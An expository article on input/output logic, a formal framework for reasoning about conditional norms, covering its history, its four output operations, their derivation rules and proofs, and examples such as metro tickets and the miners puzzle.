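# Input/output logic: a framework for many logics of norms

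## Why write norms as pairs instead of true or false sentences?

Input/output logic is a family of formal systems for reasoning about norms, meaning rules such as "if you travel by metro, you ought to hold a valid ticket". The logicians David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced it in 2000. They write each norm as an ordered pair of a condition and a requirement, and ask which obligations a set of pairs yields in a given situation. The pairs are neither true nor false, unlike norms in most earlier logics of obligation. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025), which connects the systems to a standard problem for automatic solvers, also uses such pairs.

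The subject belongs to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission, prohibition and related notions. The name comes from a Greek word for what is binding or proper. According to the historical chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, fourteenth-century logicians already knew that "obligatory" and "permitted" behave much like "necessary" and "possible". Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory, just as it is possible when its opposite is not necessary. Leibniz used the analogy to define the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally built a formal system in the 1920s, and the modern field grew out of Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s.

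Standard deontic logic, which emerged in the 1960s, models obligation on necessity. It writes Op for "it ought to be that p". A model contains a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) and assigns each world a set of ideal alternatives. Op is true at a world when p is true in all of its ideal alternatives, and p is permitted there when p is true in at least one of them. So passengers ought to hold tickets in our world if they hold them in all of its ideal alternatives, whether or not they hold them in ours. The analogy with necessity fails in one respect because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes, whatever is necessary is also true, whereas people often fail to do what they ought. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the label "standard" a misnomer because the field no longer treats the system as its standard.

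By the system's definition, if p is obligatory and q follows from p, then q is obligatory too, since q holds in every ideal world where p does. Stephen Langton, who died in 1228, already had a counterexample to the matching principle about willing. A man who visits his sick father necessarily has a sick father, but a man who wills the visit does not will the sickness. The same objection applies if "wills" is replaced with "ought". Makinson and van der Torre have a more basic objection to the system, which is that it assigns truth values to norms at all.

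### Norms, truth and Jørgensen's problem

A passenger can obey the ticket rule, break it, or criticise it as unfair to the poor, but it would be strange to criticise it as false. Makinson and van der Torre (2003) say in *What is Input/Output Logic?* that people may respect a norm or not, and may judge it by another norm, as when they judge a law morally, but that it makes no sense to describe a norm as true or false.

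Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen saw in the late 1930s that norms are a problem for logic if they are neither true nor false. On the usual account, a conclusion follows from premises when it cannot be false while the premises are true, so sentences that are never true or false can be neither premises nor conclusions. Yet people seem to reason with commands all the time. *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* (Hilpinen 2006) repeats Jørgensen's example: "Love your neighbour as yourself; love yourself; therefore, love your neighbour." The conclusion seems to follow just as it would in an ordinary syllogism. Alf Ross named the puzzle "Jørgensen's dilemma" in 1941.

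Dubislav's remedy was to pair each command with a statement and apply logic to the statements. Jørgensen followed him, splitting "Risto, close the door!" into an imperative factor and a content, "Risto closes the door". He held that one command follows from another when its content follows from the other's content. Ross observed that this leaves hardly any need for a special logic of commands. In 1939, Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey proposed replacing truth with satisfaction, where a command is satisfied when what it commands is the case. Both proposals handle simple commands well enough but run into difficulty with conditional norms. The obvious content of the ticket rule is the plain conditional "if you travel by metro, you hold a ticket", which has logical properties the rule lacks.

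Jørgensen also considered translating a command into the statement that somebody is issuing it. Von Wright, Erik Stenius, Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin later drew a similar distinction between a norm and a statement about what a code requires. The same sentence can express either. "Metro passengers must hold a valid ticket" lays down a rule in the operator's regulations, but in a guidebook it reports the rule and may be out of date. Philosophers call such a report a normative proposition. It is true or false, so ordinary logic applies to it.

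Alchourrón and Bulygin thought it a serious mistake to assume that reports about norms follow the same logic as the norms themselves. Standard deontic logic contains the law that if p is obligatory, then not-p is not obligatory. This law fails for reports, because a legislator can enact two incompatible rules, and it is then true that the legal system requires p and also true that it requires not-p.

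Hilpinen, by contrast, holds that a norm and a report of it have the same content and differ only in use. When a proper authority says "you are required to close the door", saying so makes it true. When a bystander says it, its truth depends on what the authority has done. Norms then have contents that can be true or false, their logic is the logic of those contents, and Jørgensen's problem goes away without any new notation. This is a serious alternative, but it also counts the logical consequences of what the authorities have said as part of a body of norms. Determining what follows from an "ought" sentence requires already having a deontic logic, which Makinson wanted to do without.

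### Makinson's restart

In "On a fundamental problem of deontic logic" (1999), Makinson criticised logicians for routinely applying "and", "or" and "most spectacularly" "not" to norms, and for using models that "blithely assign truth values to norms in possible worlds" (quoted in van der Torre and Hansen 2008, *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic*). The fundamental problem was to rebuild deontic logic without treating norms as true or false. Makinson and van der Torre credit Stenius (1963) with the first serious attempt, followed by Alchourrón and Bulygin (1981) for unconditional norms, and then Alchourrón (1993) and Makinson (1999) for conditional ones.

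Van der Torre and Hansen show a fairly easy way to handle unconditional norms. They list propositions that each describe what would satisfy one of the commands in force, such as "passengers hold tickets" and "passengers keep their feet off the seats". They then count Op as true when p follows logically from the list. This gives truth values to statements about the commands but not to the commands themselves. If the list is consistent, the resulting laws are those of standard deontic logic, so doubts about whether norms can be true or false are not by themselves a reason to give up those laws.

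Conditional norms are harder to represent because a list of requirements has no place for their conditions. Adding "if you travel by metro, you hold a ticket" to the list as another proposition would give the plain conditional again. Makinson and van der Torre instead keep the condition separate from the requirement.

### The pair, the code and the facts

Ruter's *Ticket inspection! Here's what you need to remember*, a page from Oslo's public transport operator, states that passengers must be able to show a valid ticket every time they travel, and that inspectors can fine those who cannot. Let a stand for "you are travelling by metro" and x for "you hold a valid ticket". The norm is the ordered pair (a,x), which reads "if a, then x ought to be the case", where a is the body and x is the head. Both are ordinary sentences that are true or false, but the pair is not a sentence, so "not" and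 "or" cannot be applied to it.

A normative code, G, is a set of such pairs; here G = {(a,x)}. The input, A, is the set of statements taken as facts of the situation, say A = {a}. The output, out(G,A), is the set of statements that the code makes obligatory in that situation. In this framework, a norm is different from an obligation. The ticket rule is in force even when nobody is travelling, but it yields an obligation to hold a ticket only when the input implies a.

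The step from the norm (a,x) and the fact a to the obligation x is called factual detachment. In its barest form it is a matter of looking things up: go through the input, and whenever a statement there is the body of some pair in G, collect the head. In symbols,

G(A) = {x : (a,x) ∈ G for some a ∈ A}.

Xavier Parent and van der Torre, who wrote the input/output chapter in the handbook of Gabbay and colleagues, regard detachment as the only assumption the framework needs, and think hardly anybody could reject it. Someone who sincerely asserts "if a, then x ought to be the case" and accepts a, but won't conclude that x ought to be the case, has not understood the word "if". Rival theories explain conditional obligation by ranking situations, so that x is obligatory given a when x holds in the best situations where a holds. Parent and van der Torre see it as an advantage that detachment doesn't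 presuppose such a ranking.

However, a simple lookup is too literal to be of much use. Suppose the only statement in the input is "you are travelling by metro and it is raining". That sentence is not the body of any pair in G, so the search finds nothing, although the passenger is travelling by metro. Or suppose the head of the norm were "you hold a valid ticket and can show it". The search would return that whole sentence, but not "you hold a valid ticket" on its own.

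Classical consequence, written Cn, deals with both cases. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A in ordinary propositional logic. It contains A itself. Adding statements to A never removes anything from Cn(A), and applying Cn a second time adds nothing new. The simplest output operation applies Cn before the search and again after it:

out(G,A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

The inner Cn derives a from "you are travelling by metro and it is raining". The search then finds (a,x) and returns x, and the outer Cn adds whatever follows from x. Makinson and van der Torre single out four output operations, which differ in how much further processing they allow, and give each a variant that also returns the inputs as outputs.

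Makinson and van der Torre call logic the code's "secretarial assistant". It prepares information before it goes into the code, unpacks what comes out, and sometimes coordinates the two. In input/output logic the code turns inputs into outputs, whereas in the traditional picture logic drives the inference from premises to conclusions. The step from metro travel to tickets comes entirely from Ruter's rule. Logic could not derive that step from an empty code, and it does not determine whether the rule is a good one.

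### Why the pair is not a conditional

The pair (a,x) differs from the ordinary conditional a → x, "a implies x", which Makinson and van der Torre call the norm's materialization. The table compares the two in three situations, using the simplest output operation for the pair.

| Facts of the situation | Output of the code {(a,x)} | What follows from the facts plus a → x |
|---|---|---|
| You are travelling by metro (a) | x and its consequences | both a and x, and their consequences |
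| You hold no ticket (not-x) | only logical truths | not-x and not-a: you are not travelling by metro |
| You are travelling without a ticket (a, not-x) | x and its consequences | every sentence whatever |

In the first situation, the conditional returns the input fact as an output. This is harmless in ordinary reasoning, where a is still true after one has drawn conclusions from it. But here the outputs are obligations, and being on the metro does not make it your duty to be there. In the abstract of *Input/Output Logics* (2000), Makinson and van der Torre describe the processes they study as resembling inference, except that inputs are not in general among the outputs. Parent and van der Torre criticize the preference-based logics of Bengt Hansson and David Lewis for containing the law "if x is the case, then x is obligatory".

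The second situation concerns contraposition, the step from "if a then x" to "if not-x then not-a", which is valid for conditionals but not for norms. Hansen and van der Torre (2008) show this in *The Input/Output Logic Framework* by the same calculation as in the table: no norm in the code has a body that follows from not-x, so the search finds no norm to apply. In the metro example, "if you have no ticket, you ought not to travel by metro" is a sensible rule, but it is a separate norm, which an operator can add to the code as the pair (not-x, not-a). The failure is clearer in other cases. Parents of a six-year-old ought to send the child to school, but it does not follow that parents who keep the child at home ought not to have a six-year-old.

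The third situation is that of the fare dodger, who travels without a ticket. These facts contradict the norm's materialization, a → x, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. They don't contradict the pair, whose output still contains the requirement to hold a ticket. (Which obligations apply once someone has irreversibly broken a norm is a harder question, with a large literature.) Denying a → x also doesn't repeal the rule, since it only reports the offence of travelling without a ticket. The conditional is true of anyone who stays at home, but it would be odd if a rule became true because people stopped using the metro.

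Writing norms as pairs still leaves some oddities. The output always contains the logical truths, so even a code with no norms makes it "obligatory" that you either travel or do not. Standard deontic logic has the same feature.

### Do derivations create new norms?

The way logicians work with these systems seems to conflict with this modest picture of logic as a secretary. Besides defining the output operations directly, Makinson and van der Torre characterise them by rules for deriving one pair from another. One of these rules, strengthening the input (SI), permits the step from (a,x) to (b,x) whenever a follows from b. If r stands for "it is raining", SI leads from (a,x) to (a∧r, x), the norm that if you travel by metro in the rain, you ought to hold a valid ticket. This looks like a new norm inferred from an old one, since Ruter never issued a rule about rainy days. If logic can produce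 new norms, it is more than a secretary, and we again face Jørgensen's question of how one thing without a truth value can follow from another.

A pair in a derivation is shorthand for a statement about the code, and that statement is true or false. As Hansen and van der Torre explain, to write that (b,x) belongs to out(G) is by definition to write that x belongs to out(G,b). Written out in full, SI is the claim that if x is in out(G,a), and a follows from b, then x is in out(G,b). For the simplest operation, this holds because everything that follows from a also follows from b, so b triggers every norm that a triggers, and the output for b contains the whole output for a. This is ordinary mathematical reasoning from truths to truths, and it adds no norms to G, which still has one member.

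There is less agreement on how to describe the result. Broersen and colleagues class input/output logic as a logic of normative propositions, and contrast it with a separate line of work on the logic of imperatives. Van der Torre and Hansen's course notes instead treat the outputs as norms. In their account, input/output logic models the judge of the Latin maxim "give me the facts and I will give you the law", while the imperative tradition models an adviser who reports what the law requires. The definitions fit the description by Broersen and colleagues better, because the claim that x is in out(G,A) is either true or false. A judge and an adviser who apply the same operation to the same code and facts will reach the same answer. If the judge then orders the passenger to pay for a ticket, that order is a separate act whose force comes from the judge's office rather than the calculation.

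## How do norms and facts produce obligations?

Two judges who apply different output operations to the same code and the same facts can disagree about what is obligatory. Colombo Tosatto, Boella and colleagues (2012), in *Abstract Normative Systems*, have a small example from an imaginary set of cottage regulations. Write o for "you own the cottage", i for "you have an ID card" and k for "you carry your ID card", with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". The code is

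G = {(o,i), (¬o,i), (i,k)}.

Owners must have a card, non-owners must have one too, and whoever has a card must carry it.

Suppose the judge knows nothing about the person concerned. The person either owns the cottage or doesn't, and the code requires a card in both cases, so it seems that the person ought to have one. But the known facts don't establish the condition of any single norm. If the card is obligatory, it is also unclear whether the person must carry it, because the rule about carrying applies to people who have a card, and this person may not have one.

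In 2000, Makinson and van der Torre defined four operations that differ in whether they allow reasoning by cases and whether they let obligations serve as inputs to further norms. There is one operation for each combination.

### The four operations

The simplest is the one already applied to the metro ticket:

out1(G,A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

Makinson and van der Torre call the operation out1 simple-minded output. In *A geometrical view of I/O logic*, Gabbay, Parent and van der Torre (2019) describe it as a journey. Each sentence is a point, and the sentences that follow from it lie above it. A traveller starts at the facts and can go only upwards, except by crossing a bridge. Each norm is a bridge from its body to its head, which may lie in a different part of the map. After crossing the bridges within reach, the traveller combines the heads and continues upwards, but in out1 cannot then cross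 any more bridges.

With no facts, A is the empty set ∅, and Cn(A) contains only logical truths such as o∨¬o. It doesn't contain o, ¬o or i, so no norm applies and the output is also just the logical truths. If the input is o, the norm (o,i) applies and the output is Cn(i), which contains "you have an ID card" and whatever follows from it. The rule about carrying still doesn't apply, because i is an obligation here and not a fact.

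Basic output allows reasoning by cases:

out2(G,A) = ∩{Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}.

The condition A ⊆ V means that V contains everything in A, and ∩ keeps only what all the listed sets have in common. A complete set is either L, the set of all sentences, or a maximally consistent set, which is a consistent set that would become inconsistent if any other sentence were added. A maximally consistent set fully describes one possible state of affairs. For every sentence b, it contains either b or ¬b, and if it contains b∨c, it contains b or c. When o, i and k are the only basic sentences, there are eight maximally consistent sets, one for each way of making the three true or false.

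The operation out2 yields what the code requires in every complete description of the world that agrees with the facts. In the example, every complete description contains o or ¬o, so at least one of the first two norms always applies and i is always in the result. But some complete descriptions contain ¬i but not i, so the rule about carrying doesn't apply in them. Therefore out2(G,∅) = Cn(i).

The restriction to complete sets is essential, because if V could be any set that contains A and all its own consequences, Cn(A) would be one of the candidates, and the intersection would contain nothing beyond out1(G,A). A complete set settles every question that the facts leave open. The different cases can lead to different requirements. If owners must pay a tax and tenants must pay a deposit, then according to out2, someone who is either an owner or a tenant ought to pay the tax or the deposit.

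The operation that recycles its outputs, without reasoning by cases, is simple-minded reusable output, or reusable output for short:

out3(G,A) = ∩{Cn(G(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ G(B)}.

Here B must contain the facts, everything that follows from its own members, and the head of every norm whose body it contains. Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015), in *Input/output logic*, give an equivalent step-by-step version from Audun Stolpe's doctoral thesis. Begin with A₀ = out1(G,A). At each step, add the current output to the facts, apply out1 again, and put the results together:

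Aₙ₊₁ = Cn(Aₙ ∪ out1(G, Aₙ ∪ A)).

The final output is everything that appears at some stage. For a cottage owner, A₀ is Cn(i), A₁ is Cn(i,k), and every later stage is the same as A₁. With no facts, the process never starts, because out1 yields no card. The definition returns Cn(G(B)) rather than B, so owning the cottage is used in the calculation but does not become an obligation.

Basic reusable output combines the two ideas:

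out4(G,A) = ∩{Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V ⊇ G(V), V complete}.

The complete sets must now also contain the heads of the norms that apply in them. This rules out every consistent description of the world in which the person has no card, since the code requires a card in all of them. The remaining sets all contain i, so the rule about carrying applies in each one, and out4(G,∅) = Cn(i,k).

| Operation | With no facts | With the fact that you own the cottage |
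|---|---|---|
| out1, simple-minded | only logical truths | have the card |
| out2, basic | have the card | have the card |
| out3, simple-minded reusable | only logical truths | have the card and carry it |
| out4, basic reusable | have the card and carry it | have the card and carry it |

In general, out2 and out3 each yield at least as much as out1, and out4 yields at least as much as any of the others. The table shows that neither out2 nor out3 includes the other. Of the two, only out2 requires the card when there are no facts, and only out3 requires an owner to carry it.

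L is included to handle facts that contradict each other. It is the only complete set that contains such facts, so without it there would be nothing to intersect. Since L contains the body of every norm, contradictory facts make every norm in the code apply. They make every sentence obligatory only if the heads also contradict each other.

Out3 and out4 also use L when the facts are consistent but break a norm. Suppose the earlier metro code, where (a,x) requires travellers to hold a ticket, also requires passengers with dogs to use a lead. If somebody travels without a ticket, the input is {a, ¬x}. Any set that out3 or out4 can use must contain a, and therefore x, which contradicts ¬x, so the only such set is L. Both operations then apply the whole code, including the rule about leads, even if the traveller has no dog. Out1 and out2 still output only the ticket requirement and its consequences.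 Makinson and van der Torre later added consistency constraints to deal with broken norms.

### The rules of derivation

Another way to find obligations is to derive pairs from the code using rules. As before, a pair (a,x) in a derivation means that x is in out(G,a).

| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| SI, strengthening the input | deriving (b,x) from (a,x), if a follows from b |
| WO, weakening the output | deriving (a,y) from (a,x), if y follows from x |
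| AND, conjoining outputs | deriving (a, x∧y) from (a,x) and (a,y) |
| OR, reasoning by cases | deriving (a∨b, x) from (a,x) and (b,x) |
| CT, cumulative transitivity | deriving (a,y) from (a,x) and (a∧x, y) |

A derivation may start from any norm in G and from the pair (⊤,⊤), where ⊤ stands for a logical truth. SI, WO and AND together characterise out1. Adding OR gives out2, adding CT gives out3, and adding both gives out4.

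Out4 requires people to carry a card, whatever the facts. The derivation begins with OR, which gives (o∨¬o, i) from (o,i) and (¬o,i). SI gives ((o∨¬o)∧i, k) from (i,k), and CT combines these two results into (o∨¬o, k). Because every b implies o∨¬o, SI then gives (b,k) for every b.

Combining SI and CT as in this derivation gives a useful rule, transitivity, which derives (a,y) from (a,x) and (x,y). The rule also covers deontic detachment, the step from an obligation x and a norm (x,y) to the obligation y even if x is not a fact. Whether norms license OR and CT is disputed.

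### Why the definitions and the rules agree

A set of rules characterises an operation if it is both sound and complete. The rules are sound if every pair they derive belongs to the output, and complete if every pair in the output can be derived. For an input with several statements, the derivation may use any conjunction of them. Makinson and van der Torre proved soundness and completeness for all four operations.

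A short derivation is often the easiest way to show that something is obligatory. Failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't, so the definition is better for showing that something isn't obligatory. For example, one complete set containing ¬i is enough to show that out2 doesn't require people to carry a card when there are no facts. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* points out another limitation of the rules, which is that each derivation establishes a single obligation and doesn't describe the whole output.

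We prove soundness by checking the rules one at a time. The check that out2 satisfies OR, given in Parent and colleagues' 2015 course handout, begins by assuming that x is in both out2(G,a) and out2(G,b). We need to show that x is in out2(G,a∨b), which means that x is in Cn(G(V)) for every complete set V containing a∨b.

Any such V must contain a or b. If V is L, it contains both. If V is maximally consistent and contained neither, it would contain ¬a and ¬b, which contradict a∨b. If V contains a, then Cn(G(V)) is one of the sets whose intersection defines out2(G,a), and x is in that intersection, so x is in Cn(G(V)). If V contains b, the same reasoning applies with out2(G,b). So x is in Cn(G(V)) for every complete V containing a∨b, which means x is in out2(G,a∨b).

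This argument fails for out1 because Cn(a∨b) normally contains neither a nor b. It works for out4 with little change, since the extra requirement on V is the same for all three inputs.

The proof for CT is similar. Assume that x is in out3(G,a) and y is in out3(G,a∧x), and let B be any set that contains a, its own consequences, and the heads of the norms that apply in it. By the first assumption, x follows from G(B). B contains G(B), so x is in B, and therefore a∧x is too. By the second assumption, y is in Cn(G(B)). SI, WO and AND are easier to prove. For example, AND holds for out1 because any set that contains x and y and is closed under consequence contains x∧y.

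The completeness proof for out1 turns the definition into a derivation. If x is in Cn(G(Cn(A))), then x follows from the heads x₁, …, xₙ of finitely many norms whose bodies follow from the facts. Let a be the conjunction of the facts needed to derive those bodies. SI gives (a,x₁), …, (a,xₙ), AND combines these into (a, x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ), and WO then gives (a,x). If no norm applies, x must be a logical truth, and (a,x) follows from (⊤,⊤) by WO and SI.

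For out2, the argument proves the contrapositive. Suppose x isn't derivable from A. Let S be the set formed by going through all the sentences of the language in order and adding each one to A unless it would make x derivable. If some b and its negation ¬b were both missing from S, then x would be derivable from S together with either one. By OR, x would be derivable from S together with b∨¬b. But b∨¬b is a logical truth and adds nothing, so x would be derivable from S alone, which the construction excludes. SI likewise ensures that S contains its own consequences, so S is complete. By the result for out1, x isn't in Cn(G(S)). Since S is a complete set containing A, x isn't in out2(G,A).

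The proof for out3 combines the facts with everything derivable from them and uses CT to show that their joint consequences form a set B of the required kind. For out4, the original proof also needs a lemma that if (b,x) is a norm in the code, adding the plain conditional b→x to the facts produces no new obligations.

These proofs also show how much ordinary logic each operation relies on. In *Intuitionistic Basis for Input/Output Logic*, Parent, Gabbay and van der Torre (2013) replaced classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which b∨¬b is not a law. They found that the same rules still characterise out1, out2 and out3, after a suitable change to the definition of out2, but the outputs can differ. Without facts, an intuitionistic version of out2 doesn't require an ID card, because the judge can't assume that the person either owns the cottage or does not. The proof for out4 fails at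 the lemma about b→x, and the paper left open which rules characterise the intuitionistic version. Simple-minded output needs the least logic. Gabbay, Parent and van der Torre's geometrical version of it uses only one connective, conjunction, although their proof covers only finite codes and inputs.

### Input worlds and an ideal world

The definitions of the four operations look rather different, which makes the operations hard to compare. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, describe them more uniformly, using models that each have one output world and any number of input worlds. They suggest reading the input worlds as different ways the real world might be, and the output world as an ideal one where people fulfil all the obligations that apply.

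For out1, a model satisfies the norm (a,x) if x is true in the output world whenever a is true in all the input worlds. A pair (b,y) belongs to out1(G) when every model that satisfies all the norms in G also satisfies (b,y). Out2 is defined the same way, but with at most one input world. In any single world the person either owns the cottage or doesn't, but if two input worlds differ on this, neither norm about ownership applies. Out3 again allows any number of input worlds, but when a norm applies, its head must be true in the input worlds as well as the output world. Out4 has this requirement and allows at most one input world. Out3 and out4 therefore treat obligations as already fulfilled in the real world when computing what else is obligatory.

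Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also reduce each operation to a finite check. For out2, a sentence y is obligatory given b if two conditions hold. First, the heads of all the norms together imply y. Second, for every subset of the norms, either b implies that at least one norm in the subset has a true body, or the heads of the norms outside the subset together imply y.

The ID card passes this test when there are no facts. Setting aside both norms about ownership doesn't make it fail, since o∨¬o is always true, and setting aside only one of them leaves the other, whose head is i. Carrying the card fails the test when only (i,k) is set aside, because there are no facts to imply i, and the two remaining norms both have the head i, which doesn't imply k.

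A code with n norms has 2ⁿ ways of setting some aside, so this method isn't fast for a long statute. But the paper proves that, in the worst case, deciding whether something is obligatory is about as hard for any of the four operations as deciding whether a propositional formula is a logical truth. Reasoning by cases and recycling outputs therefore don't make the worst case significantly harder.

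### Making the inputs into outputs

The throughput version of each operation, marked with a plus sign, also returns the facts as outputs. Let I be the set of all pairs (b,b), one for every sentence b. Then

out⁺(G,A) = out(G ∪ I, A).

In derivations, this corresponds to the identity rule ID, which allows the pair (a,a) to appear at any point without premises.

ID makes it your duty to be on the metro once you are there, and it also causes trouble when somebody breaks a rule. When a passenger has no ticket, the code contributes x and the facts contribute ¬x, and this contradiction makes every sentence obligatory under every throughput operation. Throughput makes better sense when the pairs represent ordinary reasoning about facts. Makinson and van der Torre found close connections between these versions and theories of belief revision and default reasoning.

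Applied to the cottage code without facts, out1⁺ and out3⁺ yield only logical truths, and out4⁺ yields the card and carrying it. The surprise is out2⁺, which also requires people to carry the card, although out2 does not. The explanation is that once ID is available, CT follows from the other rules of basic output. Makinson and van der Torre derive it as follows, starting from (a,x) and (a∧x, y):

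1. (a∧¬x, x), from (a,x) by SI.
2. (a∧¬x, a∧¬x), by ID.
3. (a∧¬x, x∧a∧¬x), from lines 1 and 2 by AND.
4. (a∧¬x, y), from line 3 by WO, since everything follows from a contradiction.
5. (a,y), from line 4 and (a∧x, y) by OR, since a is equivalent to (a∧¬x)∨(a∧x).

In the example, a is a logical truth, x is having the card and y is carrying it. If you have a card, you must carry it. If you don't have one, the code still requires you to have one, while the rule ID makes it obligatory not to have one. Everything follows from that contradiction, including that you carry the card. So you must carry it in either case. The rules allow each step, even though this is a very bad argument about ID cards.

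So out2⁺ and out4⁺ are the same operation, and the four original operations and their four throughput versions make only seven distinct operations. This overlap depends on classical logic. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues work in a simpler setting where sentences have opposites but no logical consequences, so a contradiction doesn't imply anything further. There, out2⁺ without facts requires only having the card, and all eight operations are different.

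Besides these seven members of the family, Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas discuss four causal systems due to Alexander Bochman. These add the pair (⊥,⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction, to the starting points of a derivation. Contradictory facts then yield every sentence, instead of just the heads of all the norms and their consequences.

### The collapse into classical logic

The operation that out2⁺ and out4⁺ share is the strongest of the seven, and it turns out to be ordinary classical consequence. Recall that the materialization m(G) contains the plain conditional a→x for every norm (a,x) in the code. Makinson and van der Torre state the result as

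out4⁺(G,A) = Cn(m(G) ∪ A).

This is because the maximally consistent sets that out4 uses are exactly those that contain both the facts and m(G). Out4 uses a maximally consistent set V when V contains the facts and the head of every norm that applies in it. For each norm (a,x), such a V contains either ¬a or both a and x. In both cases it contains a→x, so it contains all of m(G). Conversely, any maximally consistent set that contains m(G) contains x whenever it contains a.

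With throughput, each of these sets V is also its own output, because ID returns everything in V and the code adds nothing else. Including L doesn't change the intersection. The sets V have in common exactly the sentences that follow from A and m(G), since any other sentence is missing from some maximally consistent set that contains A and m(G).

So with ID and OR added, a code of pairs behaves like a set of conditionals, and contraposition is valid again. For example, if the only fact is that you have no ticket, out4⁺ makes it obligatory that you are not travelling by metro. Throughput alone doesn't produce this result, since out1⁺ and out3⁺ output that you have no ticket but nothing about whether you are travelling.

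Out4 without throughput is less extreme, since it returns only what the norms require. But the argument about complete sets didn't use ID until its last step, so it shows something about plain out4 as well:

out4(G,A) = out2(G, A ∪ m(G)).

Recycling outputs while reasoning by cases amounts to basic output with the materialized code added to the facts. Suppose we add to the ticket rule (a,x) a second norm (¬a,w), which requires people who aren't travelling to wait outside the barrier, and the only fact is that somebody has no ticket. Out4 makes it obligatory for this person to wait outside the barrier, which none of the three weaker operations does, but it doesn't make it obligatory for them not to travel. The calculation uses the contraposed rule, "no ticket, so not travelling", to reach the second norm, but doesn't include "not travelling" in the output. Parent and colleagues call the rule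 behind this "ghost contraposition". The person may in fact be on a train without a ticket, but that would break the code, so none of the consistent sets used to compute out4 includes it.

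## When may one reason by cases or chain obligations?

The four operations differ only in whether they satisfy OR and CT, so choosing among them means deciding whether these two rules suit the norms in question, which logic alone can't settle. Whether OR is safe depends on what the norms' conditions describe. CT is harder to judge because some duties stop making sense when people neglect the duties they depend on.

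### Reasoning by cases

Suppose one article of a customs code requires a health certificate for plants from Peru, and another requires one for plants from Chile. A crate of plants arrives with a smudged label, and the inspectors can establish only that it came from one of the two countries. Neither condition is established, so out1 yields no obligation to have a certificate, but out2 does because the code requires one in either case.

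Out2 is clearly right here. Under out1, importers could escape the rule by smudging their labels, unless the legislature added an article for every combination of countries. The argument by cases is safe because nothing the importer does about the certificate can change where the plants grew, and because the duty depends on where they grew, not on what the inspectors know.

Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, discuss a less innocent example, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If there is going to be a nuclear war, we ought to be disarmed. If there isn't, we also ought to be disarmed. But suppose that deterrence works, so that there will be war if we are disarmed and peace if we are armed. Then we ought to be armed. Let w stand for "there will be a nuclear war" and d for "we are disarmed", and write d↔w for "d if and only if w". The code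 is

G = {(w,d), (¬w,d), (d↔w, ¬d)}.

If d↔w is the only fact, out1 applies only the norm about deterrence, because d↔w implies neither w nor ¬w. The output is Cn(¬d), which means we ought to be armed. Out2 applies the norms to every complete description of the world that contains d↔w. The consistent ones fall into two groups, those with war and disarmament and those with peace and weapons. In each group, one of the norms about war and peace requires d, while the norm about deterrence requires ¬d. The heads contradict each other in every case, so out2 makes every sentence obligatory.

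The derivation rules give the same result in three steps. OR turns (w,d) and (¬w,d) into (w∨¬w, d), SI turns this into (d↔w, d), and AND combines it with (d↔w, ¬d) to give the contradictory requirement d∧¬d.

Parent and van der Torre object to the pair (d↔w, d), which makes disarmament obligatory when deterrence works. If deterrence works, then in war we are already disarmed and can't violate the wartime norm, while in peace we are armed and can't fulfil the peacetime norm. Since we can't choose whether to comply in either case, the two norms don't support a duty to disarm when deterrence works. Parent and van der Torre concede that the "if and only if" makes the example difficult to interpret.

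Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* gives a simpler case. A smoker enjoys smoking but would much rather give it up than get cancer from it. If the smoker is going to get cancer, smoking is better than abstaining, because at least it is enjoyable. The same holds if the smoker isn't going to get cancer. So, by cases, it is better to smoke. If we turn the two preferences into norms, out2 makes smoking obligatory whatever the facts. This is bad advice because smoking affects which of the two cases comes about. Decision theorists accept such arguments only when the states of the world are independent of the available acts, and this condition fails for smoking and cancer just as it does for weapons and war.

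Charlow accepts the step that corresponds to OR, on the reading where "if I get cancer or I don't, it's better to smoke" just summarises the two preferences. Charlow instead blames the next step, to "it's better to smoke", which is an instance of modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if a then x" and a to x. This diagnosis isn't available in input/output logic, because deriving a pair whose condition is a logical truth already makes its head obligatory in every situation. Anyone who wants to block the conclusion must therefore either reject OR or refuse to put the two norms in the code.

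### Conditions that depend on what we know

A different problem arises when a choice has no effect on the facts but the person choosing doesn't know them. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) made prominent a puzzle in which flood water threatens ten miners. They are all in either the east shaft or the west shaft, but the rescuers don't know which, and there are only enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the shaft the miners are in saves all ten, and blocking the other drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, the water spreads between the shafts and one miner drowns.

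Kolodny and MacFarlane find it obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But it also seems true that if the miners are in the east shaft, the rescuers ought to block that one, and likewise for the west. Let e stand for "the miners are in the east shaft", so ¬e means they are in the west, and let x and y stand for blocking the east and west shafts. From the code {(e,x), (¬e,y)} and no further facts, out2 derives x∨y, that the rescuers ought to block one shaft or the other, but out1 does not.

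OR goes wrong here because it evaluates each case as if the rescuers knew which case they were in. If they did know, they could safely block a shaft. But their actual duty depends on their not knowing, which neither case includes.

But giving up OR is not enough to represent the example. Suppose we add the norm (⊤, ¬x∧¬y), under which the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Out1 gives the right answer as long as nobody knows where the miners are. Then someone hears tapping from the east shaft, and e becomes a fact. The new norm still applies, since SI extends it to every situation, and now (e,x) applies too. Out1 therefore requires the rescuers both to block the east shaft and not to block it. If the norms are about what to do given limited information, SI is as doubtful as OR, because learning something can remove a duty. Kolodny and MacFarlane similarly argue that a possible world where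 both shafts stay open may rank above one where the rescuers block a shaft, and then below it once the rescuers know more.

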